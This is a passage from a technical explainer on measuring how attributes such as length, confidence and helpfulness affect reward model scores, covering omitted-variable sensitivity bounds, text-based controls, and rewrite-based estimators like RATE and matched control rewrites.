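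The lasso may also drop a control that has a modest effect on the score but correlates strongly with the attribute of interest, which brings back omitted-attribute bias. In 2014, the economists Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen proposed using one lasso to predict the outcome and another to predict the variable of interest, then running an ordinary regression with every control that either lasso selects. This protects against dropping a needed control, but only if the analyst has measured it.

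It is often better to credit attributes jointly than to split the credit between them. In the same example with exact measures, suppose the two attributes together explain half of the variance in scores, an $R^2$ of 0.50. Leaving out length alone doesn't change the $R^2$, and leaving out thoroughness alone lowers it by only 0.05, because length is a good substitute. Leaving out both lowers it by 0.50. Most of the explained variance is therefore shared by the two attributes, and the regression can explain it with either one.

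Some analysts divide the shared part with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each attribute's contribution over every order of adding the attributes. Here that gives 0.27 to thoroughness and 0.23 to length. The method treats the attributes equally, but it assigns 45% of the credit to length, which has no effect. Analysts can instead report 0.50 for length and thoroughness together, which is all the data support, but a developer can't use that figure to decide whether to discourage long answers. The joint figure can also include the effects of omitted attributes that are correlated with the group.

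### How strong an omitted attribute would have to be

Sensitivity analysis starts from the estimated weight and asks how much confounding would be needed to explain it away. In principle an analyst could put guesses into the omitted-attribute formula. But an unmeasured attribute has no natural units, and several may be missing at once. Cinelli and Hazlett solve this by rewriting the formula with partial $R^2$, the share of the variation in one variable that another explains after accounting for the controls. For a weight on length $L$ in a regression of the score $r$, the bias is

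$$|\text{bias}| = \frac{s_r}{s_L}\sqrt{\frac{R^2_r\, R^2_L}{1 - R^2_L}}.$$

Here $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the score after accounting for length and the controls, and $s_L$ is the standard deviation of length after accounting for the controls. The omitted attribute explains a share $R^2_r$ of the remaining variation in the score and a share $R^2_L$ of the remaining variation in length. The ratio $s_r/s_L$ equals the weight's standard error times the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of responses minus the number of estimated weights), so readers can calculate it from a regression table.

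Suppose a regression gives length a weight of 0.30 points per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.03 and 2,500 degrees of freedom. The ratio is then $0.03 \times 50 = 1.5$. The table shows the bias from four possible omitted attributes, assuming each inflates the weight.

| Share of remaining length variation | Share of remaining score variation | Bias | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
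| 5% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 18.1% | 18.1% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 49% | 4.2% | 0.30 | 0 |

The 18.1% is the robustness value, which Cinelli and Hazlett define as the share of both kinds of variation that an omitted attribute must explain to bring the weight to zero. It depends only on the weight's t-value $t$ and the degrees of freedom:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\Big), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\text{df}}}.$$

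The t-value is $0.30/0.03 = 10$, so $f = 10/50 = 0.2$ and the robustness value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.402 - 0.04) = 0.181$. An omitted attribute that explains less than 18.1% of the remaining variance in both length and score can't eliminate the weight. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out that an attribute that explains less of one has to explain more of the other. Explaining 14.8% of both would be enough to make the weight lose statistical significance at the 5% level.

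With a hundred times as many responses, the t-value would be about 100, but $f$ and the robustness value would stay the same.

A weight with an 18.1% threshold can still be fragile when the responses are text, as the last row of the table shows. If the omitted attribute is thoroughness and it correlates with length at 0.7 after accounting for the controls, it explains 49% of the remaining variation in length. It then needs to explain only 4.2% of the remaining variation in the score to eliminate the weight. Length is especially fragile because many good qualities take more words.

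Cinelli and Hazlett also suggest reporting an extreme scenario, in which omitted variables explain all the remaining variation in the outcome. This is usually too pessimistic for human ratings, which include random variation, but it is almost literally true for a reward model, whose scores don't. The weight of 0.30 on length could therefore be entirely spurious if the combined contribution of everything omitted explained $f^2/(1+f^2)$, or 3.8%, of the remaining variation in length, which is a correlation of only about 0.2.

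The formula also covers several omitted attributes acting together, including their nonlinear effects and interactions. In that case it gives an upper limit on the bias, because the combination that best explains the score usually differs from the one that best explains length.

### Extending the bound to machine-learned controls

A linear regression can leave confounding even from attributes that the analyst has measured. If the reward rises with thoroughness and then levels off, for example, a straight-line control will miss part of the effect, and length may pick up the rest. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the bias formula to regressions in which a machine learning model handles the controls. In the simplest version, length still has a single weight, but the model can combine the other attributes in any way that fits. The bias becomes

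$$|\text{bias}| = |\rho| \times C_Y \times C_D \times S.$$

The factor $S$ is again the ratio of the remaining standard deviations. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ measure how much the omitted attributes could improve predictions of the score and of length, respectively, much like the two partial $R^2$ values in the linear case. $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors that omitting these attributes causes in the two predictions.

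That correlation can be zero even when an omitted attribute is very strong. For example, very stern and very warm answers might both run long, while the score rises steadily with warmth. Tone could then explain all the remaining variation in both length and score without biasing the weight on length, because longer answers would be no warmer on average. An analyst who knows nothing about $\rho$ can set it to 1, which gives the worst case.

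Chernozhukov and colleagues also derive bounds for average effects when an attribute's effect varies across responses. These bounds suit reward models, because an extra paragraph may well raise the score of an essay and lower the score of a definition.

Better controls can increase the scale factor $S$. Controls that predict the score well make $S$ smaller, but controls that predict length well make it larger, because they leave less variation in length for estimating the weight. In the worked example, the ratio of 1.5 could come from residual standard deviations of 1.2 for the score and 0.8 for length. If a more flexible model reduced these to 0.9 and 0.3, $S$ would double to 3. The omitted attributes would presumably have less left to explain, but any confounding that remained would bias the weight more.

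### Why the full text makes a poor control

With text, an analyst can always add more controls by using a richer numerical summary of the response. Lin and colleagues show the drawback of doing so in their study of isolated effects. To estimate the effect of one attribute, such as humor, they summarize the rest of the text and give that summary the same distribution in texts with and without the attribute.

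Their estimator combines a model that predicts the outcome with a set of weights that rebalance the texts. If the summary implies a probability $p$ that a text has the attribute, a text with the attribute gets a weight of $1/p$ and a text without it gets $-1/(1-p)$. The largest weights therefore go to texts that have the attribute when their summary makes it unlikely, or lack it when their summary makes it likely. For example, at $p = 0.99$, a text without the attribute gets a weight of $-100$.

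Lin and colleagues adapt the Chernozhukov bound to this setting:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting the outcome, which the paper calls fidelity, and $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight, which measures overlap. Lower values are better for both. For an average over all texts, $\nu^2$ is the average of $1/(p(1-p))$. It equals 4 when the dataset is balanced and the summary reveals nothing about the attribute, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

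They also define a robustness value, the estimated effect divided by $\sigma\nu$. This is the product $C_Y C_D$ at which the bound first includes zero, not a percentage like Cinelli and Hazlett's. The table applies it to an invented case in which confident responses score 0.5 points higher. For simplicity, every row uses the same estimate.

| Summary of the rest of the response | $\sigma^2$ | Probability that the response is confident | $\nu^2$ | Robustness value |
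|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few word counts | 1.0 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| Twenty rated attributes | 0.6 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.26 |
| A long embedding | 0.4 | 0.05 or 0.95 | 21.1 | 0.17 |
| The full text | 0 | 0 or 1 | Infinite | Undefined |

The embedding predicts the score better than the rated attributes do, but it also predicts almost perfectly whether the response is confident, which makes the estimate more fragile. The full text predicts the reward score perfectly, but responses with the same text can't differ in confidence, so there are no confident and unconfident responses to compare.

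Controlling for the reward model's internal state just before it produces the score removes the effect that the analyst wants to measure. That state captures everything about the text that matters for the score, so an attribute can affect the score only by changing it.

However, a summary doesn't have to be complete. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) analyzes tests that use an embedding in place of a full variable. The bias depends on how well the information lost from the embedding explains each of the two variables being tested. As with the omitted-attribute formula, the summary can therefore leave out information that is related to only one of them, for example to confidence but not to the score.

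### Tests on product reviews and weight-loss posts

Lin and colleagues tested their method on two datasets with known answers. For one, they took Amazon product reviews and generated artificial counts of "helpful" votes from ten word categories plus random noise, so they knew the true effect of each category. The categories included internet slang and words about the home. They then estimated each effect while controlling for between two and nine of the other categories.

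With more controls, the estimates generally came closer to the truth. Fidelity improved, overlap got worse, and the robustness value rose overall. But going from two controls to about five brought no improvement, and some estimates moved slightly away from the truth, though not by a statistically significant amount. With votes generated by a nonlinear model instead, the robustness value for internet slang stayed about the same up to six controls and then fell sharply, at the same point where the estimate started to move away from the truth. So adding controls did not always help, even though every control was a real cause of the outcome.

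The other dataset comes from Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide. Lin and colleagues estimated which drug made people more likely to lose over 5% of their body weight, using a clinical trial's result as the benchmark. They compared summaries ranging from word lists to embeddings. Every estimate had a 95% confidence interval that included both the trial's result and zero, so the data couldn't establish that the drugs differed or which summary was best.

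The diagnostics were more informative. The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap, and its estimate fell outside the trial's confidence interval. Compressing the embedding to 200 numbers improved its overlap and moved the estimate inside the interval. The two highest robustness values came from a set of seven attributes that GPT-3.5 had extracted from the posts and from SenteCon-Empath, which scores texts on a fixed list of word categories but takes context into account. SenteCon-Empath also came closest to the trial's result.

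This is encouraging for analysts who rate a moderate number of attributes instead of using a raw embedding. However, researchers designed the seven attributes specifically for this medical question. Some of the overlap estimates were also negative, although the quantity being estimated is an average of squares and can't be negative. This shows how noisy these diagnostics can be with about 5,000 posts.

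### When new responses differ from the audited ones

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same bound to estimating how well a model will do on one set of texts from outcomes for another set. The usual method reweights the texts with known outcomes to resemble the others, but it can correct only for differences that the numerical summary of the texts captures. The bound also allows for differences that the summary misses, whether these are in the text or outside it, such as what the writer intended.

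They tested this with GPT-4.1 on competition math problems, using the public benchmark MATH as the source and two altered versions of its problems as the targets. One version changed only surface details such as the numbers, while the other changed the reasoning needed to solve the problem. Reweighting overestimated GPT-4.1's performance on both, and by more when the reasoning had changed.

Lin and colleagues then estimated how much each summary had missed by increasing the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst case matched the actual performance. For the problems with altered reasoning, GPT-4.1's summaries missed the least. Several weaker models had nearly perfect overlap between the original and altered problems, but only because their summaries did not reflect that the problems were different, so good overlap can be a sign that summaries are missing relevant information.

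With a reward model, an analyst can use this procedure to check a decomposition. The analyst predicts scores for new responses using the attribute weights from the audit distribution, then compares them with the reward model's actual scores, which are easy to obtain. If the predictions are systematically wrong, omitted attributes are a likely reason, although the errors could also occur because a linear equation can't fit a curved relationship. Accurate predictions don't prove that the individual weights are right, because errors in the weights of correlated attributes can cancel.

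### Choosing a plausible strength for what nobody measured

One objection to all these bounds is that they replace one unverifiable assumption with another. The analyst no longer has to assume that nothing is missing, but still has to judge how strong the missing attributes could be. The data can't settle this, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that they can't even refute the assumption that the bias is zero.

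Cinelli and Hazlett reply that measured attributes can serve as benchmarks. In the Darfur study, injury was associated with a score 0.097 higher on an index of pro-peace attitudes, and the robustness value was 13.9%. The attackers targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of the remaining variation in injury. It would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. A confounder three times as strong would reduce the estimate to 32% of its original size, leaving it positive but no longer statistically significant.

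The same reasoning applies to the length weight of 0.30. If formatting explains 8% of the variation in length that the other controls leave unexplained, a missing attribute equally closely tied to length would explain about 8.7% of what remains once formatting is also in the regression. To reduce the weight to zero, it would have to explain 42% of the remaining variation in the score. A reader can argue about whether such an attribute exists, which is more productive than objecting in general that something may be missing.

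Researchers used to benchmark an omitted variable against a measured one by taking the measured variable's apparent strength directly from the regression that leaves out the omitted variable. Cinelli and Hazlett show that the omission itself can distort this figure, and they provide formulas that correct for the distortion.

Lin and colleagues set benchmarks for text by removing information from it. In the weight-loss study, they removed word categories such as exercise and healing from the SenteCon-Empath summary, one at a time, and measured how much explanatory power was lost. They also masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts themselves, which reduced explanatory power much more. Even at the level set by this larger loss, the lower bound on the estimated effect stayed above zero, but the bound doesn't include sampling error, and the confidence interval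 included zero. In the 2026 paper, they used a richer embedding as a stand-in for the full text. Training with an allowance for omitted variables helped most at a strength of about 0.8 in a dataset about emotion and 0.06 in one about hate speech, so analysts can't adopt one standard value for every dataset.

There are also many reasonable definitions of "as strong as". *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* points out that each leads to a different robustness check, and that the result depends on which variables happen to be observed. In an application in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022), results for outcomes based on behavior were quite robust, while whether results for outcomes based on questionnaires counted as robust depended more on a subjective cutoff.

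This problem is worse for reward models than it was in Darfur. Analysts tend to measure what is easy to count, such as words and headings, and leave out what is hard to judge, such as correctness and relevance. The missing attributes may therefore be stronger than any of the measured ones, and a benchmark based on formatting would make the length weight look much more robust than it is. A better benchmark is an attribute that could plausibly explain the scores instead of length, such as thoroughness, even if the analyst can get ratings for only a few hundred responses. Those ratings are enough to estimate roughly how much of the remaining variation in length and in the score the attribute explains. The bias formula then shows whether omitting an attribute that strong would matter. If it would, the analyst can rewrite a sample of responses to change their length directly.

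## Rewriting responses to change one attribute at a time

An analyst who edits one attribute of a response and scores it again doesn't have to list the attributes that might confound the comparison. Editing thousands of responses by hand would take too long, so analysts use language models to rewrite them. The rewrites usually change more than the analyst asked for, and the main difficulty is keeping those extra changes from affecting the estimate.

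### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues call their method RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator). It starts from responses labeled by whether they have the attribute of interest. The naive estimate, the difference in average score between responses with and without the attribute, is confounded.

A single rewrite removes much of this confounding. GPT-4o is told to make a short response longer, or a long one shorter, and to change nothing else. The estimated effect of length is the longer version's score minus the shorter version's. Both versions have the same topic and make the same points, so these can't confound the comparison. But despite the instruction, GPT-4o also corrects typos and smooths clumsy sentences. Only the rewritten version gets this cleanup, so the estimate includes the cleanup's effect too.

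RATE therefore has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, this time restoring the attribute's original value, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for the rewrite of response $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,}\\ r\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ lacks it.} \end{cases}$$

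RATE leaves out the original response's score and compares two texts that GPT-4o has cleaned up. The effect of the cleanup should therefore cancel when the analyst averages over many responses.

One of their examples answers the question of why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. The scores come from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 named scores.

| Version | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
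| Original, labeled short | 72 | 0.113 |
| Rewrite to make it longer | 118 | 0.127 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite to make it shorter | 56 | 0.138 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the extra length raised the score by 0.013 points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests that it lowered the score by 0.011 points. The original contained a garbled phrase about muscles contracting, which GPT-4o fixed in the first rewrite. That fix may account for some of the apparent benefit of length.

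It is possible to work out how much bias each method leaves. Let $b$ be the part of the score that depends on attributes the rewriter may change by accident, such as typos. For a response that has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate contains the error $b(\text{original}) - b(\text{rewrite})$. For a response that lacks it, the error is $b(\text{rewrite}) - b(\text{original})$. If half of the responses have the attribute and rewriting brings $b$ to the same average level in both groups, the average error is

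$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar b_{\text{with}} - \bar b_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the two averages are over the original responses. The naive estimate contains the whole difference, so a single rewrite removes only half of this part of the bias. Suppose typos cost two points, every response with the attribute has typos, no other response does, and the attribute itself has no effect. The naive estimate is then −2, the single-rewrite estimate is −1, and RATE gives 0.

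The second rewrite adds little to the cost. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### What has to be true for the side effects to cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that a rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction. For example, GPT-4o may fix typos, but it has to be equally likely to fix them whether it is making a review more positive or more negative.

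Rewriting twice removes changes that both rewrites share, but not changes that reverse along with the attribute. For example, GPT-4o might add a bulleted list whenever it lengthens a response and remove the list whenever it shortens one. The longer rewrite would then always have a list and the shorter one never would. If the reward model gives 0.4 points for a list and nothing for length, RATE would wrongly attribute those 0.4 points to length.

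Something similar happened in one of the examples that Reber and colleagues drew at random. The original response listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares people to do. GPT-4o made it negative by writing that the degree is "unable to" do these things, then made it positive again by restoring the original claim. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039 and then rose to 0.109. RATE counts the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version was also false. Among the other positive responses in that sample, the largest difference was 0.024.

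The second assumption is that the side effects of rewriting change the score by the same amount whether or not the response has the attribute. Suppose a reward model gives one point for confidence, but only in responses without typos, and half of the original responses contain typos. Making the original responses confident would raise the score by 0.5 points on average. GPT-4o corrects the typos in both rewrites, so RATE compares only texts without typos and reports an effect of 1, twice the average effect on the original responses.

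RATE also relies on the rewriter making the requested change. This is a problem for helpfulness, because GPT-4o can easily delete useful facts from a response but can't recover them from the shortened version alone. For example, it turned a response about treatments for anxiety into the unhelpful "There are pills and talking." When GPT-4o had to make that helpful again, it wrote a request for more details about the pills. The original, the unhelpful rewrite and the second rewrite scored 0.164, 0.047 and 0.040, so by RATE's calculation helpfulness slightly lowered the score. In another case GPT-4o replied to the text instead of rewriting it.

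For the seven responses labeled helpful in the random sample, a single rewrite gives an average effect of 0.038, while RATE gives almost exactly zero. Seven responses are far too few to estimate the effect of helpfulness, but they show that RATE's double rewrite can make an estimate worse when the first rewrite destroys information.

Reber and colleagues describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions, meant only to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer. To check for side effects, they compare the scores of original responses with those of twice-rewritten versions, which should match if the rewriter changed only the attribute. For HH-RLHF responses rewritten for sentiment, the two score distributions clearly differed. This shows that a single rewrite would be biased there, but not whether the side effects cancel in RATE.

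### Tests with planted correlations

To check for cancellation, Reber and colleagues created datasets in which they knew roughly what the effect should be. In the first test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and scored the reviews with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open reward model.

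One review that started with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel without the typos and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE's estimate is that it has no effect. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the share of misspelled words increased, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

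The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because the classifier's output should depend on whether a review is positive, not on its length. Reber and colleagues sorted film reviews into four groups by sentiment (positive or negative) and length (long or short), and sampled from these groups to make eleven datasets of equal size. They give that size as 9,374 reviews, but the group counts they list add up to about 9,150. In the first dataset, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

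The naive estimate of length's effect rose sharply as this correlation grew. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate did not move. The drift could have occurred because GPT-4o's rewrites made each review's sentiment clearer to the classifier. Shortened positive reviews would then score higher than the originals, and lengthened negative reviews would score lower, so length would seem to lower the score in both cases. RATE avoids this because it compares two rewrites.

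In a third test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores for 5,148 responses while increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate grew with the correlation. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and RATE's were somewhat more stable.

These tests are good evidence that RATE resists correlations in the original data, but weaker evidence that it gets the size of an effect right. The expected effect was about zero in the first two tests, so a method that always returned zero would have passed both. In the third test the effect should have been positive, but nobody knew how large it was. Planting a correlation also can't reveal side effects that reverse with the attribute. In the example with bulleted lists, RATE's estimate would be 0.4 points at every level of correlation, so it would appear stable.

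An analyst can still run the same kind of test on any attribute with little extra work by resampling responses that already have rewrites. If the estimate changes with the correlation, the side effects are not cancelling out. If it stays constant, the analyst still has to read the rewrites for other changes that accompany the attribute, such as lists that appear only in the longer versions.

### Naive and causal estimates for real reward models

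Reber and colleagues then compared RATE with the naive estimate for three reward models from 2024 that scored well on RewardBench, a public benchmark. The models were FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, which NCSOFT trained to be less biased than FsfairX. The responses were film reviews, answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and other attributes.

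The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. Confounding can therefore make an effect look smaller as well as larger. For instance, the naive estimate for sentiment would be too small if the negative reviews were more detailed than the positive ones and the reward models gave detailed reviews higher scores.

The results also changed the comparison between FsfairX and OffsetBias. NCSOFT had tried to reduce length bias, among other biases, in OffsetBias, and the naive estimates suggested that it had succeeded. According to RATE, the improvement was smaller, and OffsetBias may have started to penalize complexity as a side effect. A developer who measures bias with confounded estimates could therefore overstate both the original problem and the benefit of the fix.

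Reber and colleagues conclude from the results for length that length bias may "actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations". On this view, long answers tend to score higher, but mostly because of other attributes they have.

Part of the gap could instead come from a difference in word counts. The naive estimate compares responses that were already long or short, while RATE compares a lengthened and a shortened version of the same response, which may differ much less in length. Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 points for every 100 words. If the long responses average 300 words more than the short ones, the naive estimate is 0.3 points even without confounding. If the two rewrites differ by only 60 words, as they did in the answer about stretching, RATE gives 0.06. Dividing each estimate by its difference in word count would make them comparable.

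### Correct answers made verbose

A later study, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), did find length bias in every reward model it tested. It tested whether the models still prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer is long-winded. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, solve grade-school math problems many times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times longer with the same final answer, which raised their average to 477 words.

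A reward model that scores only correctness should score the correct solution higher equally often in both versions. The table shows how often each model did so and how strongly its scores correlated with response length on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The DeBERTa model dates from 2023 and the others from 2025.

| Reward model | Prefers concise correct solution | Prefers verbose correct solution | Correlation of score with length |
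|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but it usually chose the correct solution when it was much longer. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers of these models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses.

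The last column supports Reber and colleagues' warning about naive estimates. Scores rose with length for all five models, yet four of them preferred an incorrect solution more often when the correct one was made verbose. An analyst with only the correlations would get the direction wrong for this kind of lengthening. The correlations pool responses to different prompts, and the longer responses on RewardBench 2 may also be better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 candidate responses to the same prompt, the correlations were much weaker, averaging 0.10 in absolute value for general instructions and 0.08 for math problems.

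DeBERTa is a counterexample to the broader claim that length bias is mostly an artifact. It could not recognize correct solutions here, so its strong preference for the verbose ones must come from something the rewriting added, probably the extra words or the extra explanation.

The two studies are hard to compare directly because they made different edits. Reber and colleagues asked for a longer text with nothing else changed, while Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation, detail on each step and additional context, which changes thoroughness as well as length. The newer models' drop in accuracy could therefore be due to tedious explanations of simple arithmetic rather than word count.

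The two studies also measured different outcomes. RATE estimates an average change in score, while Fein and colleagues counted how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one. Suppose two reward models both subtract 0.5 points from correct solutions for verbosity. If one usually scores correct solutions two points above incorrect ones, its rankings will hardly change, but if the other usually scores them only 0.3 points higher, it will rank incorrect solutions first most of the time. The fall of 25 percentage points for the AllenAI model therefore doesn't show that it penalizes verbosity more than the Skywork models do. Fein and colleagues' count is still the better measure for a developer who wants to know whether verbosity can make a reward model rank a wrong answer first.

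Only the verbose solution in each comparison is a rewrite, so the side effects of rewriting don't cancel. A small language model that triples the length of a solution may introduce mistakes or make the argument harder to follow, and a lower reward score would then be justified. The rewrite may also have a different style. In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues found that reward scores correlate with how typical a response is of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Style is probably a smaller problem in the math test, where Llama wrote both the originals and the rewrites, than it would be if GPT-4o rewrote text by Reddit users.

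The two studies tested different reward models on very different material, film reviews and math problems, so both could be right about the models they tested. A more direct comparison would apply RATE to the math solutions, by having Llama shorten each verbose solution again and comparing the scores of the verbose and shortened versions. Scoring verbose versions of the incorrect solutions would also help. If those lost as many points as the verbose correct ones, the newer models would be penalizing verbosity in general, and would still score correct solutions higher than equally verbose incorrect ones.

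### Matched control rewrites

Another way to cancel side effects is to make two separate rewrites of the original response, one that changes the attribute and one that doesn't. The second serves as a matched control. Suppose the original response scores 2.0 points, a more verbose rewrite scores 2.6 and a control rewrite scores 2.5. The verbose rewrite gained 0.6 points, but the control gained 0.5 from rewriting alone, so verbosity accounts for 0.1.

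Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, a paper from September 2026, use this idea in a system that edits reward models to make them less sensitive to superficial attributes. They work with the reward model's internal state just before it produces the score. Write $h(y)$ for that state, a long list of numbers. For verbosity, they take the change caused by the attribute rewrite and subtract the change caused by the control:

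$$\big[h(y_{\text{verbose}}) - h(y)\big] - \big[h(y_{\text{control}}) - h(y)\big] = h(y_{\text{verbose}}) - h(y_{\text{control}}).$$

As in RATE, the original response is not part of the final comparison. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state $h$, plus a constant, so any side effect that cancels in $h$ also cancels in the score.

Matched controls have an advantage over RATE when side effects build up with repeated rewriting. RATE compares a text that GPT-4o has rewritten once with one it has rewritten twice, and the second pass may fix errors that the first one missed or lose more of the content. With a matched control, both texts have gone through the rewriter once. A control also doesn't require the rewriter to restore information it has already deleted. However, the control has to produce the same side effects as the attribute rewrite. A model that rephrases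 a response at the same length may make fewer factual errors than one that has to invent two more paragraphs, and the control can't cancel those additional errors.

Liu and colleagues use matched controls for only two of their seven attributes, verbosity and the use of emojis and exclamation marks. For length, formatting and confidence, they rewrite responses in both directions, for example making some longer and others shorter. For sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, they adjust the rewrites to remove general effects of rewriting. They study hedging by comparing existing responses, without rewrites.

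As a second safeguard, their system learns a separate number for each attribute that tracks how much of it a response contains, plus one extra number for changes that rewriting tends to cause whichever attribute is being changed. They call these changes artifacts. If every rewrite makes the text more polished, for instance, the extra number should capture the polish so that the system doesn't treat it as part of length or confidence.

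The evidence that this works is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the system without the part that makes the extra number capture artifacts. They then compared how much this version and the full system improved five reward models on three benchmarks where superficial attributes can mislead them.

| Benchmark | Average gain with artifact training | Average gain without it |
|---|---|---|
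| RM-Bench-Hard | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 18.0 points | 15.3 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 6.9 points | 6.1 points |

The gains are in percentage points of accuracy. Artifact training helped on average, but one of the five reward models improved more without it on all three benchmarks, and two others did so on at least one. Artifact training also made almost no difference to how closely the learned numbers tracked their attributes in other responses. The experiment kept the matched controls throughout, so it doesn't show how much they contribute.

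### Which attributes can change alone

Some edits change very little besides the attribute. Fein and colleagues tested hedging by putting the same answer in two fixed sentences, one that simply states it and one that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was hedged, the five reward models preferred it to an unhedged incorrect answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The hedged sentence is a few words longer, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop. This result is far more convincing than a regression weight on confidence, which could reflect that confident answers are more often correct.

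It describes only one way of hedging, though. A sentence of doubt at the start of a short answer may matter more than a "probably" in the middle of a long one. Adding fixed phrases gives clean comparisons but covers few of the ways responses express doubt. A language model can fit the hedging to each response, but it is more likely to change other attributes as well.

Even a trivial attribute can be hard to isolate when a language model rewrites the text. To make a film review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When it changed the opening back to a consonant, the phrase became "My ex-girlfriend". Both rewrites contain the added "ex-", so the error cancels when RATE compares them.

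Sentiment works well for film reviews, because a writer can like or dislike the same film. It makes less sense for factual text or neutral questions. When GPT-4o had to give a question about folding clothes a negative sentiment, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues check for such cases and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

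Making a response more thorough without changing anything else is harder, because the rewriter has to supply relevant points that the original left out, and those points may be wrong. The analyst also has to decide whether to hold length fixed, as in a regression. If the word count stays the same, the response may become dense or lose its examples.

Removing points from a response is easier than adding them. An analyst could have a language model delete one relevant point from a thorough answer and, as a control, delete a redundant passage of the same length from another copy. The difference in score between the two copies would estimate the point's effect apart from its length. This estimate wouldn't show how much a thin answer would gain from adding a point.

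When the answer is a single fact, a rewrite can change its correctness and almost nothing else. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in a sentence about Australia's capital leaves the length and style nearly the same. In a math solution, however, changing only the final number makes it contradict the steps above it, so a lower score could be due to the contradiction rather than the wrong answer. Changing the steps as well makes the wrong solution consistent but alters more of the text. Fein and colleagues avoided the problem by using incorrect solutions that Llama had produced on its own, so their correct and incorrect solutions can differ in other ways too.

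The rewriter also has to know the right answer to correct a wrong one. If the rewriter often fails, RATE will compare two wrong answers and underestimate the effect of correctness. Giving the rewriter a verified answer would solve this for math problems and factual questions, but not for advice or essays, which may have no agreed answer.

Neither Reber and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues rewrite responses to change correctness or thoroughness, the most likely confounders of length and confidence. This omission matters less than it would in a regression. To estimate the effect of confidence with a regression, an analyst needs a good measure of correctness for every response. With rewrites, the analyst only has to change how confident a response sounds without changing its claims. Checking that the claims stayed the same is much easier than rating how correct they are.

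## Which weights predict what a trained policy will write

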